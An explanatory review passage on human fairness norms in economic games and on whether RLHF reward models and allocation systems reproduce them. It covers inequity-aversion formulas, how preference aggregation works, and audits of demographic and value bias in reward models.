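# Do AI reward models and allocation systems hold fairness norms like those of people?

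## What people treat as a fair share, and how it is measured

People who divide money, goods or help usually care about who ought to get what, as well as about the total and their own gain. Economists and psychologists study these views as distributive preferences, which are rankings of ways to divide something that show in people's choices or judgments. A fairness norm is a shared rule about who should get what, which people follow partly because others follow it and expect them to. The question here is whether two kinds of AI system, reward models and allocation policies, hold anything similar. A reward model is a network that developers train on human comparisons to score outputs, so that they can use the scores to train another model. An allocation policy is any rule or trained system that turns information about claimants into shares or priorities, such as the order in which people on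 a waiting list get a flat.

### Four principles

Rosa and Piet spend a day packing boxes, and their supervisor has 120 dollars to divide between them. Rosa packed 80 boxes and Piet 40. Piet is behind on his rent and will lose his room unless he pays 90 dollars by Friday. Rosa has savings.

Equality gives Rosa and Piet 60 dollars each. Merit, the principle that shares follow contribution or effort, gives Rosa 80 and Piet 40, at a dollar a box. Need bases shares on how badly off each claimant would be without help, so Piet gets at least the 90 dollars that keep him housed. Efficiency favours the largest total benefit, whoever receives it. If the total stays at 120 dollars under every split, efficiency measured in money favours none of them. If a bank charge takes half of whatever Piet receives, efficiency gives everything to Rosa. If the supervisor measures benefit in welfare instead of dollars,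 efficiency may favour Piet, for whom the money does more good.

Merit can also be measured in more than one way. Suppose Piet packed half as many boxes because his tape dispenser kept jamming. He still gets 40 dollars if merit is measured by boxes packed, but 60 if it is measured by effort. Much of the research below depends on this difference between what people did and what happened to them.

In 1975, the social psychologist Morton Deutsch distinguished three principles for dividing rewards, which were equity (reward in proportion to contribution, or merit), equality and need. He argued that groups use equity when they care most about productivity, equality when they care most about good relations, and need when they care most about their members' welfare. Later evidence is consistent with people using several principles at once. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini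 and Khanna, 2025) cites a 2003 survey by the economist James Konow among the work showing that recipients' needs and merits influence a division when the person dividing knows something about the recipients.

Equality is easy to recognise when people divide money but harder when they divide goods, because two people can value the same item differently. Theorists of fair division therefore use finer concepts. Equitability means that everyone values their own share equally highly or, where that is impossible, that the gap is as small as possible. Envy-freeness means that nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Maximin, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, means choosing the division that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Hosseini and Khanna show how much these criteria can differ, using three items that one person values at 45, 20 and 35 and another at 35,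 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Value each puts on their own share | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 and 35 | Equitability |
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 and 40 | Envy-freeness |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | Maximin |
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | Efficiency (largest total) |

The equitable division discards an item and leaves both people worse off than they could be. The maximin division leaves the first person envious, because she values the other bundle at 55 and her own at 45. In experiments by Herreiner and Puppe, people given similar puzzles leaned towards equitability, often more than towards envy-freeness.

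### Three games and a spectator

People can tell an interviewer they believe in fairness without giving anything up, so economists prefer to watch them divide real money. Three games have become standard for this.

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to pass to a second player, who has no say. A first player who cares only about money passes nothing.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both receive their parts, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a self-interested proposer who foresees this offers next to nothing. A rejection therefore shows that the responder cares about something besides money, since it means giving up the offered share. A generous offer is harder to interpret, because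 the proposer may want to be fair or may just fear rejection.

Third-party punishment adds an onlooker to a dictator game. The onlooker sees how the dictator divided the money and can give up some of her own to reduce the dictator's payoff. She lost nothing in the division, so punishing the dictator looks more like enforcing a norm than taking revenge.

In all three games the decider has money at stake, so the result combines fairness and self-interest in one number. The impartial-spectator design separates them by asking a person to divide money between two others. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Konow used this design in 2000 with undergraduates in Los Angeles, who mostly paid workers in proportion to what each had produced.

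The same review describes the version of the experiment used in the country comparisons discussed later. Researchers pair workers who have done a real task on an online labour platform. One worker in each pair provisionally earns 6 dollars and the other nothing. In the Luck treatment, a lottery picks the winner. In the Merit treatment, the more productive worker wins. The Efficiency treatment also uses a lottery, but the loser receives only 1 dollar for every 2 taken from the winner. A spectator then leaves the earnings unchanged, moves some of the money, or equalises them. The choice has real consequences for the workers, and comparing treatments shows whether spectators respond more to the source of the inequality or to the money lost in reducing it.

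### A formula for inequity aversion

The most widely used model of such behaviour comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, which appeared in 1999. They keep the economist's usual assumption that people like money and subtract two penalties. For n players with payoffs x₁ to xₙ, the utility of player i is

$$U_i(x) = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

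The first sum adds up how far the others are ahead of player i, and its weight, α (alpha), measures aversion to disadvantageous inequity. The second adds up how far player i is ahead of the others, and its weight, β (beta), measures aversion to advantageous inequity. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) loosely describes these two aversions as envy and guilt. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the weight of the penalties the same regardless of group size. "Inequity" here means a departure from equal payoffs, regardless of merit. Fehr and Schmidt justify equal payoffs as the benchmark because, in the laboratory, strangers arrive as equals and the experimenter assigns roles at random.

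They assume that people mind being behind (measured by α) more than being ahead (measured by β), so β is no larger than α. They also assume that β lies between 0 and 1. A person with β equal to 1 would throw away a dollar to shrink her lead by a dollar, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A person with α equal to 4 would give up one dollar to reduce a richer person's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

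The dictator game shows the formula at work. Let the dictator hold 10 units and give away g, with g no more than 5. She keeps 10 − g, the other player has g, and she is ahead by 10 − 2g. Her utility is

10 − g − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g.

Up to an even split, each unit she gives away changes her utility by 2β − 1. She therefore keeps all 10 if β is below 0.5 and gives away half if it is above 0.5. With β at 0.3, keeping everything gives her a utility of 7 and an even split gives her 5. With β at 0.6, keeping everything gives her 4 and an even split still gives her 5. She never gives more than half, because she would then have less money and also less than the other person.

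The formula gives a minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game. A responder who accepts a share s below one half gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), and one who rejects it gets zero, so she accepts only if s is at least α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is 2 units out of 10 when α is one third and 3 units when α is 0.75, and it stays below one half however large α is.

The linear formula predicts behavior in the ultimatum game well, but Fehr and Schmidt admit that the data clearly refute its prediction for the dictator game. It predicts that dictators will give either nothing or half, with gifts in between only if β is exactly 0.5. Yet in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 percent of dictators gave more than nothing but less than half. The formula can account for such gifts if the penalty for being ahead grows faster than the gap. For instance, if the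 penalty equals one sixteenth of the squared gap, a dictator with 10 units does best by giving 3. However, researchers must then also choose the shape of the curve, and a β estimated with a straight line is not comparable with a parameter estimated with a curve.

Fehr and Schmidt's model is also self-centred, as they say themselves, because players compare themselves with others but do not care about gaps among the others. Suppose a spectator earns 10 dollars and divides 6 between two workers. Her leads over the two workers total 14 dollars whether she splits the money 6 and 0 or 3 and 3, so the linear formula gives her no reason to prefer either split. Real spectators do care how the money is split, for reasons the formula leaves out. Values of α and β that describe a player with money at stake therefore do not tell us how she would divide money between strangers.

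Selfish-looking choices also do not prove selfish preferences. Roth and colleagues ran a market game in the United States, Slovenia, Israel and Japan in which nine players each made an offer to a tenth, who accepted or rejected the highest one. In all four countries, the tenth player was receiving almost the whole gain within about six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this happens whatever the values of the players' inequity-aversion parameters, α and β. No single bidder can prevent an unequal result, so even a strongly inequity-averse bidder tries to end up on the better side of it. Fehr and Schmidt also leave open why α and β are positive. A person may reject a low offer because she dislikes the inequality or because she wants to punish a proposer she considers unkind, and either motive can produce the same parameter values.

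### Giving and refusing

*Dictator games* (Engel 2025, first published in 2011) is a meta-study of more than a hundred dictator experiments. On average, dictators gave away 28.3 percent of the money, but 36 percent of them gave nothing. The average combines groups who behave quite differently. In the Forsythe experiment, roughly a fifth of dictators kept everything and a fifth split the money evenly. Andreoni and Miller found about 40 percent doing each.

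The 28 percent figure depends a good deal on how the experiment is set up. Hoffman and colleagues reported in 1994 that double-blind procedures, which hide each dictator's choice even from the experimenter, cut giving by about half. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, found his results robust with one important exception: dictators give less when the rules also allow them to take money from the other player. Some of what looks like generosity is probably a response to being watched, or to rules that allow giving but not taking.

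People offer more when the other side can refuse, as in the ultimatum game. A 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found an average ultimatum offer of 40 percent of the pot and an average rejection rate of 16 percent. Responders often reject low offers, and do so less as the offer rises, but the average rate understates their willingness to refuse because very low offers are rare. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt pooled, with 875 decisions, 71 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the pot and under 4 percent were below 20 percent. The pattern persists with large stakes. When Cameron ran the game in Indonesia with a pot worth about three months of the players' income, 57 percent of offers were still just below an even split, though she had only 37 pairs.

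Offers in both games also differ between societies. Work reviewed in *Social preferences across different populations* links higher offers to greater exposure to markets, but the review notes that Engel's dictator-game data may conflict with this finding.

### Merit against luck

In most of these experiments, nobody has earned the money being divided, so equality, merit and need all imply an even split and people have little to disagree about. They start to disagree when the players produce the money themselves.

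Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, put a production stage before a dictator game. Each player chose how much to invest and received a rate of return set by the experimenters, so output depended partly on choice and partly on luck. If one player invests 200 at a fourfold return and another invests 100 at a twofold return, they have 1,000 to share. An egalitarian accepts no inequality from choice or luck and gives each player 500. A libertarian accepts inequality from both and gives each player what they produced, 800 and 200. A meritocrat accepts differences due to choice but not luck, so she divides the total in proportion to investment, giving about 667 and 333. The researchers matched each player with several partners so that they could estimate how common each ideal was while accounting for self-interest. They found that a substantial fraction of players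 held each of the three ideals.

The spectator design measures the same types without the influence of self-interest. The egalitarian share is the proportion of spectators who equalise even in the Merit treatment, and the libertarian share is the proportion who accept inequality in the Luck treatment. The meritocratic share is the proportion who accept inequality under Merit minus the proportion who accept it under Luck. Each spectator in the international study sees only one treatment, so the method can estimate these shares for a population but can't classify individuals. It also assumes that anyone who lets a lottery winner keep the money would let a productive worker keep it too.

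Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden ran the experiment with Americans and Norwegians. They measured the inequality a spectator left in place with a Gini index that is 0 when the two workers end up equal and 1 when one of them has everything. The index was about 20 percentage points higher in the United States and 15 in Norway when the inequality came from merit rather than luck. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every treatment. This gap came from more libertarians among the Americans and more egalitarians among the Norwegians, while the share of meritocrats was about the same in both countries. The cost of redistribution had no significant effect on the Americans and only a weak one on the Norwegians.

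The largest test so far extends this to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) find in *Fairness Across the World* that the source of inequality matters substantially more to people everywhere than the cost of removing it, and that disagreement between countries is mostly about whether inequality due to luck is fair. According to *A global geography of justice*, a newspaper account of the working paper in Il Sole 24 Ore, spectators left an average Gini of 0.366 when luck had decided the earnings, 0.678 when merit had, and 0.417 when luck had decided them but equalising destroyed part of the money. In that last case, a great many spectators chose to give each person 2 dollars rather than leave one with 6 dollars and the other with nothing.

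Views differ widely between countries. Support for the meritocratic view is strongest in the West, and Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* puts Norway and China at opposite ends of the range. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, the press release for the study's journal publication in September 2026, reports that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance. The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking of countries. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that about half of people worldwide are meritocratic, 30 percent egalitarian and just under 20 percent libertarian, but it also reports that 35 to 40 percent of people in China accept inequality from luck, which is hard to reconcile with the majority in the press release.

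People disagree about fairness within countries as well as between them. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) found that MBA students in the United States are less likely to be strict meritocrats than the broader population, which matters if people like them go on to set pay and policy. "The human norm" is therefore a distribution of views, and its average may not match anyone's view. In the 60-country Luck treatment, for example, spectators could choose only a Gini of 0, 0.5 or 1, so none of them chose the average of 0.366. An AI system that always equalised lottery winnings would act much like Norwegian spectators but unlike the majority in China and India. A finding that an AI system does or does not divide "like people" therefore means little unless we know which people it was compared with.

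Beliefs about what causes inequality also complicate the comparison. A meritocrat accepts an income gap if she thinks effort produced it and objects if she thinks luck did, so two people with the same principle can reach opposite verdicts. Almås and colleagues find that people worldwide think luck plays a larger role than merit in the inequality around them, and the evidence in their earlier review is consistent with a self-serving bias in such beliefs. The spectator experiment avoids this problem by telling everyone how the money came about. Surveys about taxes or welfare do not, so their answers mix views on what is fair with guesses about how the rich got rich.

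## What it would take for a trained system to hold a fairness norm

Suppose an AI system splits the supervisor's 120 dollars equally between Rosa and Piet, and does the same in a thousand similar cases. Someone who concludes that the system "has a fairness norm" could mean three things. The first is that its outputs match a pattern people call fair. The second is that it has a stable preference for fair outcomes, which persists when the case is reworded and when the system has to give up something else to act on it. The third is that it follows a norm, dividing fairly because others do so and expect it to. A calculator that halves every number fits only the first meaning. A person can also follow a norm of equal division without caring about equality, so evidence of a norm is not automatically evidence of a preference, or the reverse.

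The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a social norm precisely enough to test. A rule is a norm in a population if enough members know that it applies to a certain type of situation and prefer to follow it only under two conditions. They must believe that enough other people follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough other people think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others might punish or reward them.

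Counting fair divisions can't establish that a fairness norm exists, because people can behave regularly without following a norm. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to. What salary she would ask for does depend on a norm, because she would not ask for pay in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Finding no fair divisions can't rule out a norm either, because norms can operate where nobody sees anyone comply. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt.

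The definition doesn't require conscious deliberation. Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, so the question is what someone would do if her expectations changed. Researchers can ask the same question about a machine. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, distinguish what people expect others to do from what they believe others think they ought to do. An experimenter could tell an allocation system that other supervisors pay by the box, or that the packers think supervisors should, and see whether its split changes. If the split stays at 60 and 60 whatever the system learns about others, the system has something closer to a habit or a moral rule than to a norm. If the split changes, the result is ambiguous, because a language model may treat the information as an instruction.

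Preferences and norms are not entirely distinct. Bicchieri and Sontuoso point out in *Game theoretic accounts of norms* that some theories of social preferences also make fairness depend on what a player believes the other players will do. These theories don't include the second expectation, about what people think ought to happen.

### Sensitivity to a rule

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, put norm-following into a utility function. Let a dictator divide 2 units and keep x, where the norm is an even split. Her utility is

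$$U(x) = x - \varphi\, g(|x-1|)$$

Here φ (phi) is her sensitivity to the norm, and g is a penalty that grows faster the further she departs from it. If g is the square of her distance from the norm, she keeps 1 + 1/(2φ) units, up to the full 2. She keeps both units when φ is 0.5 or less, 1.5 when φ is 1, and 1.1 when φ is 5.

In this game, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's formula predicts the same choices as a curved version of Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, because the distance from an even split is half the gap between the players. Choices in an ordinary dictator game therefore can't show whether someone is following a norm or dislikes inequality. The predictions differ when the norm changes. If the dictator has earned the money and the norm is that she may keep it, the formula predicts that she keeps it all, however high her φ, while a sufficiently inequity-averse dictator would still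 share.

### Four tests

A system passes the relevance test if its choice changes with morally relevant features and stays the same when irrelevant ones change. An experimenter could double the number of boxes Piet packed, then swap the two names or the order in which they appear. Researchers have to say in advance which principle they are testing, because the number of boxes is irrelevant under an egalitarian principle. Relevance also depends on the situation. Bicchieri notes that the rules for allocating organs fairly differ from those for allocating PhD places. Passing the test shows that a system uses the right information about the claimants, but not that it has a preference, since a spreadsheet that pays a dollar a box would also pass.

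Experimenters can also change the question format by asking for a split in free text, offering a menu of splits, or having the system rate each split separately. If its answers are consistent, the pattern belongs to the system and was not created by a particular question. Consistency is necessary for a stable preference but not sufficient, since a system could repeat a memorised rule just as consistently. It is also easy to make the test too strict, because some changes to a dictator game, such as letting the dictator take money as well as give it, arguably alter the situation and not just the wording, and a norm follower should respond to them.

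A cost test checks whether fair behaviour persists when it leaves the agent worse off. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov ran an unusually clean one on people. Each participant started with 8 euros and walked a stick figure past five red traffic lights, losing 0.08 euros for every second the task took. The instructions gave the rule as waiting for green, but participants could walk on at any time without a penalty. Waiting at all five lights cost about 2 euros and benefited nobody, so a selfish person and an inequity-averse person should both have ignored the rule. The time people waited was a proxy for φ.

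If a system keeps choosing the fair option as it has to give up more to do so, fairness has some weight against whatever else guides its choices. The system may still be following an order, like the people at the lights, and a benevolent person would make the same sacrifice. A system that divides money between others has no share of its own to lose, so the sacrifice has to be something like a smaller total. Most people give less when giving costs them more, so a system that chose the fair option whatever the sacrifice would be unlike them.

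The transfer test uses unfamiliar cases. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's experiments, people who waited longer at the lights gave more as dictators and demanded more as ultimatum responders, although they did not make higher ultimatum offers. A disposition measured in one setting predicted behaviour in a very different one. For a language model, the case must be new to its training text, which contains many dictator games. If the system passed, it would be less likely that it had memorised the answers, but the result wouldn't show whether it had extended a preference, a norm or a formula. Failure would be ambiguous too, because norms cover types of situation and a new case may fall outside them.

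A system could pass all four tests and still divide the same way after learning that nobody else divides that way. To show that it follows a norm, researchers would also have to vary the expectations and know which norm applies to a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, found that people rate dictator-game offers as less appropriate when a language model makes them on someone's behalf.

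### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers can train a system on people's judgments without writing down a fairness rule. A language model produces two answers to a prompt, for instance "give each of them 60 dollars" and "give Rosa 80 and Piet 40". A rater picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the two scores into a probability that a rater prefers the equal split:

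$$P(\text{equal preferred to merit}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{equal}}}}{e^{r_{\text{equal}}}+e^{r_{\text{merit}}}}$$

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the equal split and 40 the merit split. If p is the predicted probability of choosing the equal split, training minimises −60 ln p − 40 ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.6. The gap between the scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

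At this point the reward model still records the vote accurately. The minority's preference is lost in the next stage, when developers train the language model (now called the policy) to produce answers with high scores. The equal split scores higher, so a policy that only maximises reward chooses it every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a vote of 51 to 49.

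Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They measure the move by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the new probabilities of the answers with the old ones. If the penalty has weight w, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/w}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its score, then rescales the results so they add up to one. With an even starting policy and a weight of 0.1, the odds of an equal split are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the policy splits equally about 98 percent of the time.

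| Penalty weight | Equal splits, starting from 50% | Equal splits, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

The policy reproduces the raters' split only when the weight is 1 and the starting policy is even. Real starting policies are rarely even. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model often put nearly all the probability on one answer. The final policy then depends heavily on the text the model learned from before raters judged any answers. The effect of the weight is less certain in practice than in the table because real reward models are imperfect, and Xiao and colleagues say that a weight other than 1 may help correct the models' scores.

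So a divided population can produce a system that follows one rule. An experimenter who saw 98 percent equal splits might infer that the system strongly prefers equality, or that society agrees about it, even though 40 percent of the raters wanted something else. RLHF can also copy the result of a norm without copying the conditions under which people follow it, because the system reflects only what people expected when it was trained. If half of the egalitarian raters changed their minds tomorrow, the policy would keep splitting equally until someone retrained it.

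### A hidden voting rule

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* how a reward model handles disagreement among raters when there are more than two answers. If the model is trained by Bradley–Terry learning, has unlimited data and can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

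Suppose there is also a compromise that gives Rosa 70 dollars and Piet 50. Of 100 raters, 55 rank the merit split first, the compromise second and the equal split last. The other 45 rank the compromise first, the equal split second and the merit split last. A majority prefers the merit split to the compromise, but the compromise wins 72.5 percent of its comparisons on average and the merit split wins 55 percent, so the reward model scores the compromise higher. Borda favours broadly acceptable options, which may suit a question about pay, but critics say it also favours bland answers.

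The result also depends on which answers are in the training set. If the set contains nine reworded versions of the merit split, that split averages 51 percent and the compromise 50.5, so their order reverses even though nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, but somebody still has to decide which answers count as close to each other.

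Actual reward models face a further difficulty because they can't set each answer's score independently. They use the same parameters to score every answer, including answers no rater has seen. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model with a simple linear form can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. The proof doesn't show how common this is, but it means that a reward model's failure on an unfamiliar case need not reflect anything its raters believed.

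### Replies to the problem of disagreement

Some researchers want the reward model to represent disagreement directly. The standard model assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) argues that when raters disagree, training shrinks the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of 0.41 could come from 60 convinced egalitarians and 40 convinced meritocrats, or from 100 people who each waver but lean slightly towards equality. A Gaussian reward model addresses this by predicting a mean and a variance for each answer. The same paper shows that comparisons alone do not determine both quantities, so it adds two anchors.

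A single bell curve still represents two opposing groups poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that human ratings often form clusters or opposite poles instead of scattering around an average. Its reward model can predict distributions with several peaks, and does so more often where raters disagree more. This is probably the closest match so far to the fairness data, in which egalitarians and meritocrats hold different principles. But a distribution of scores doesn't determine an allocation, and if a developer averages the distribution before training the policy, each answer is again reduced to one number.

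*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) treats much of the disagreement among raters as error. It estimates how reliable each rater is and infers a "ground-truth" label from their conflicting answers. This makes sense when raters are careless, but a question of merit against equality may have no true label, and the method could mistake a consistent minority for unreliable raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues instead that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or real differences in values, and warns that even methods designed for diversity may end up selecting one target. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether raters had any stable preference before someone asked them to choose.

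Collecting two comparisons from each rater instead of one would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but a second makes this possible under fairly mild assumptions.

Other replies change how the policy uses the votes. Nash learning trains a policy to do as well as possible in direct comparisons against any rival policy. It can mix answers when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but with two answers and a 60 to 40 vote it still chooses the majority's answer every time, unless a penalty keeps it near its starting point. Xiao and colleagues instead add a reward for varied answers, sized so that the policy's probabilities match the raters' split. Their first version often produced nonsense, so they limited the method to plausible text. On Llama-2-7B,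 this reduced a measure of the mismatch between policy and reward model from 2.23 to 1.57. Halpern and colleagues also describe ensembles of reward models, in which 60 percent of the weight could go to an egalitarian model and 40 percent to a meritocratic one.

Matching the distribution of views in a population is more attractive when a system reports opinions than when it divides money. A policy that draws the equal split 60 percent of the time would sometimes pay Rosa 60 dollars and sometimes 80 for the same work. It would fail the relevance test even though it represents the raters faithfully. An allocator needs a rule to treat like cases alike, and choosing one overrides the people who prefer another.

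Developers can at least choose more carefully whose judgments they train on. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, randomly selected a panel of 145 raters from a larger pool, with quotas that matched American adults on seven characteristics. Llama models trained on the panel's judgments came closer than those trained on the full pool's to principles written by a separate representative panel of Americans. For fairness, the choice of raters could matter a great deal, since the majority view of lottery winnings in Norway is a minority view in China. Sana and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of aggregating conflicting judgments, which would remain even if a perfectly representative panel split 60 to 40.

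## Audits of learned reward models and fitted utilities

Researchers can audit a reward model more directly than a language model. A language model may refuse a question or answer it differently each time, whereas a reward model scores any text. The auditor holds the prompt fixed, varies the answer and compares the scores. She could ask how to divide the 120 dollars between Rosa and Piet and check whether "give each of them 60 dollars" scores higher than "give Rosa 80 and Piet 40". As in training, only the gap between the two scores matters.

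Three audits from 2025 and 2026 use this method to study values, demographic cues and opinions. None of them scores divisions of money. They do show what else moves a reward model's scores, and anyone testing for fairness preferences would have to control for it. (The term "reward fairness" can mislead here, since Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, use it for a consistent spread of scores across kinds of data, not for just shares among people.)

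### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Developers usually make a reward model by taking a finished language model and retraining it to output a score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the original model remains after this retraining. They audited ten leading open-weight reward models, some built from Meta's Llama models and others from Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst, that asked for a single word, as in "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary as a possible answer, so they did not have to guess which answers to compare.

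The study linked words to values using psychologists' lists of agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were of medium size, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with averages of 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models and 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based ones.

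One of the word lists covers fairness. Llama-based models ranked its words higher than Gemma-based models did on the positive prompts, with no clear difference on the negative ones. We can infer little from this about how the models would divide money, because egalitarians and meritocrats both call their own split fair. A reward model could give the word "fairness" a very high score and still favour either split.

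Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the original language models with a neat piece of algebra. The previous section gave a formula for the policy that results from training a starting policy on a reward r with a penalty of weight w. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y) = w \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)} + c$$

where c is the same for every answer. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward, namely the one that would turn the first into the second. The researchers calculated it for 21 pairs of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, giving more weight to tokens that at least one of the two was likely to produce. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap mostly grew with the size of the models.

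To test whether enough human judgments could erase the difference, the researchers trained pairs of reward models on identical data with identical settings, starting one from Llama 3.2 3B and the other from Gemma 2 2B. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. On a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the gap, and reward models built from Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the other two. Another group trained a Llama and Gemma pair on more than 630,000 comparisons and still found a large gap, although its training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities, which may explain the result.

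We saw earlier that the starting policy affects the final policy through the penalty for moving away from it. These results show that it can also do so through the reward model's scores. If a reward model favours equal splits, part of the reason may be text that nobody wrote as a judgment about fairness.

### Adding a cue about the speaker

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, attributed most of the bias to the human comparisons instead. They made two copies of a single answer and opened one with "I am a woman" and the other with "I am a man". Because the rest of the text was identical, an unbiased reward model should choose each copy about half the time.

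Researchers trained reward models on comments from four Reddit forums, using upvotes as the measure of preference, and on machine-written answers that Anthropic had published with human ratings. A Llama 2 7B reward model trained on the legal-advice forum chose the copy labeled as a woman's over the one labeled as a man's in about 90 percent of cases, and over an unlabeled copy in 98.8 percent.

The label also mattered when one answer was better than the other. This reward model normally agreed with the upvotes 79 percent of the time, but agreement fell by 18 percentage points when the researchers added "I am a woman" to the worse answer only. On a forum about human resources, labelling the better answer as a man's and the worse as a woman's reduced agreement to 47 percent, which is below chance. Race labels had similar effects. On the Reddit data, answers labelled "I am black" tended to score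 above those labelled "I am hispanic", which tended to score above those labelled "I am white", and answers without a label scored lowest. On the Anthropic data, answers without a label generally scored highest or close to it, perhaps because a claim to be human looks out of place in machine-written text.

These reward models fail the relevance test because the quality of legal advice doesn't depend on the adviser's gender. But the cue describes the person giving the answer, not someone claiming a share, so we can't infer from the audit whether a reward model would favour giving Rosa more than Piet because she is a woman. The aid experiments discussed later vary the claimants.

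Kumar and colleagues also checked the language models before any preference training and found that their preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", for example, while Falcon-7B did the opposite. Training on the same comparisons made their preferences much more alike, so the researchers think the bias comes mainly from the data. Christian and colleagues found that differences between the original models outlast training. Both may be right, because training can only overwrite what the comparisons cover. Forum comments may contain plenty of evidence about how readers rate people who mention their identity, but very little about whether freedom is greater than love. Comparisons about how to divide money between two workers are probably rare in these datasets, so the choice of original model could matter a good deal for fairness.

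Kumar and colleagues largely removed the labels' effect on accuracy by adding versions of each training example with randomly chosen labels and the same preferred answer, so that the labels no longer predicted which answer was preferred. Training on race labels also somewhat reduced the effect of gender labels, and vice versa, with little loss of accuracy overall. This method works when developers agree that a feature is irrelevant, but they might not agree about the number of boxes Piet packed.

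### Whose opinions score highest

The third audit, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), compares reward models with groups of people. It used seven open-source reward models to score every available answer to survey questions. One of its two opinion datasets comes from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and covers 493 questions and 60 demographic groups.

Suppose a question asks whether people in the same job should get the same pay, and a reward model scores the answers "always", "sometimes" and "never" at 1, 0.5 and 0. Elle converts these scores into proportions with the formula that reward models use for comparisons, extended to more than two answers. This gives 51, 31 and 19 percent, which the audit treats as the reward model's distribution of opinion. If a group of people answered 30, 40 and 30 percent, the audit then measures how far answers would have to move along the scale,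 on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Here the distance is 0.32 steps. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 2 steps, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match.

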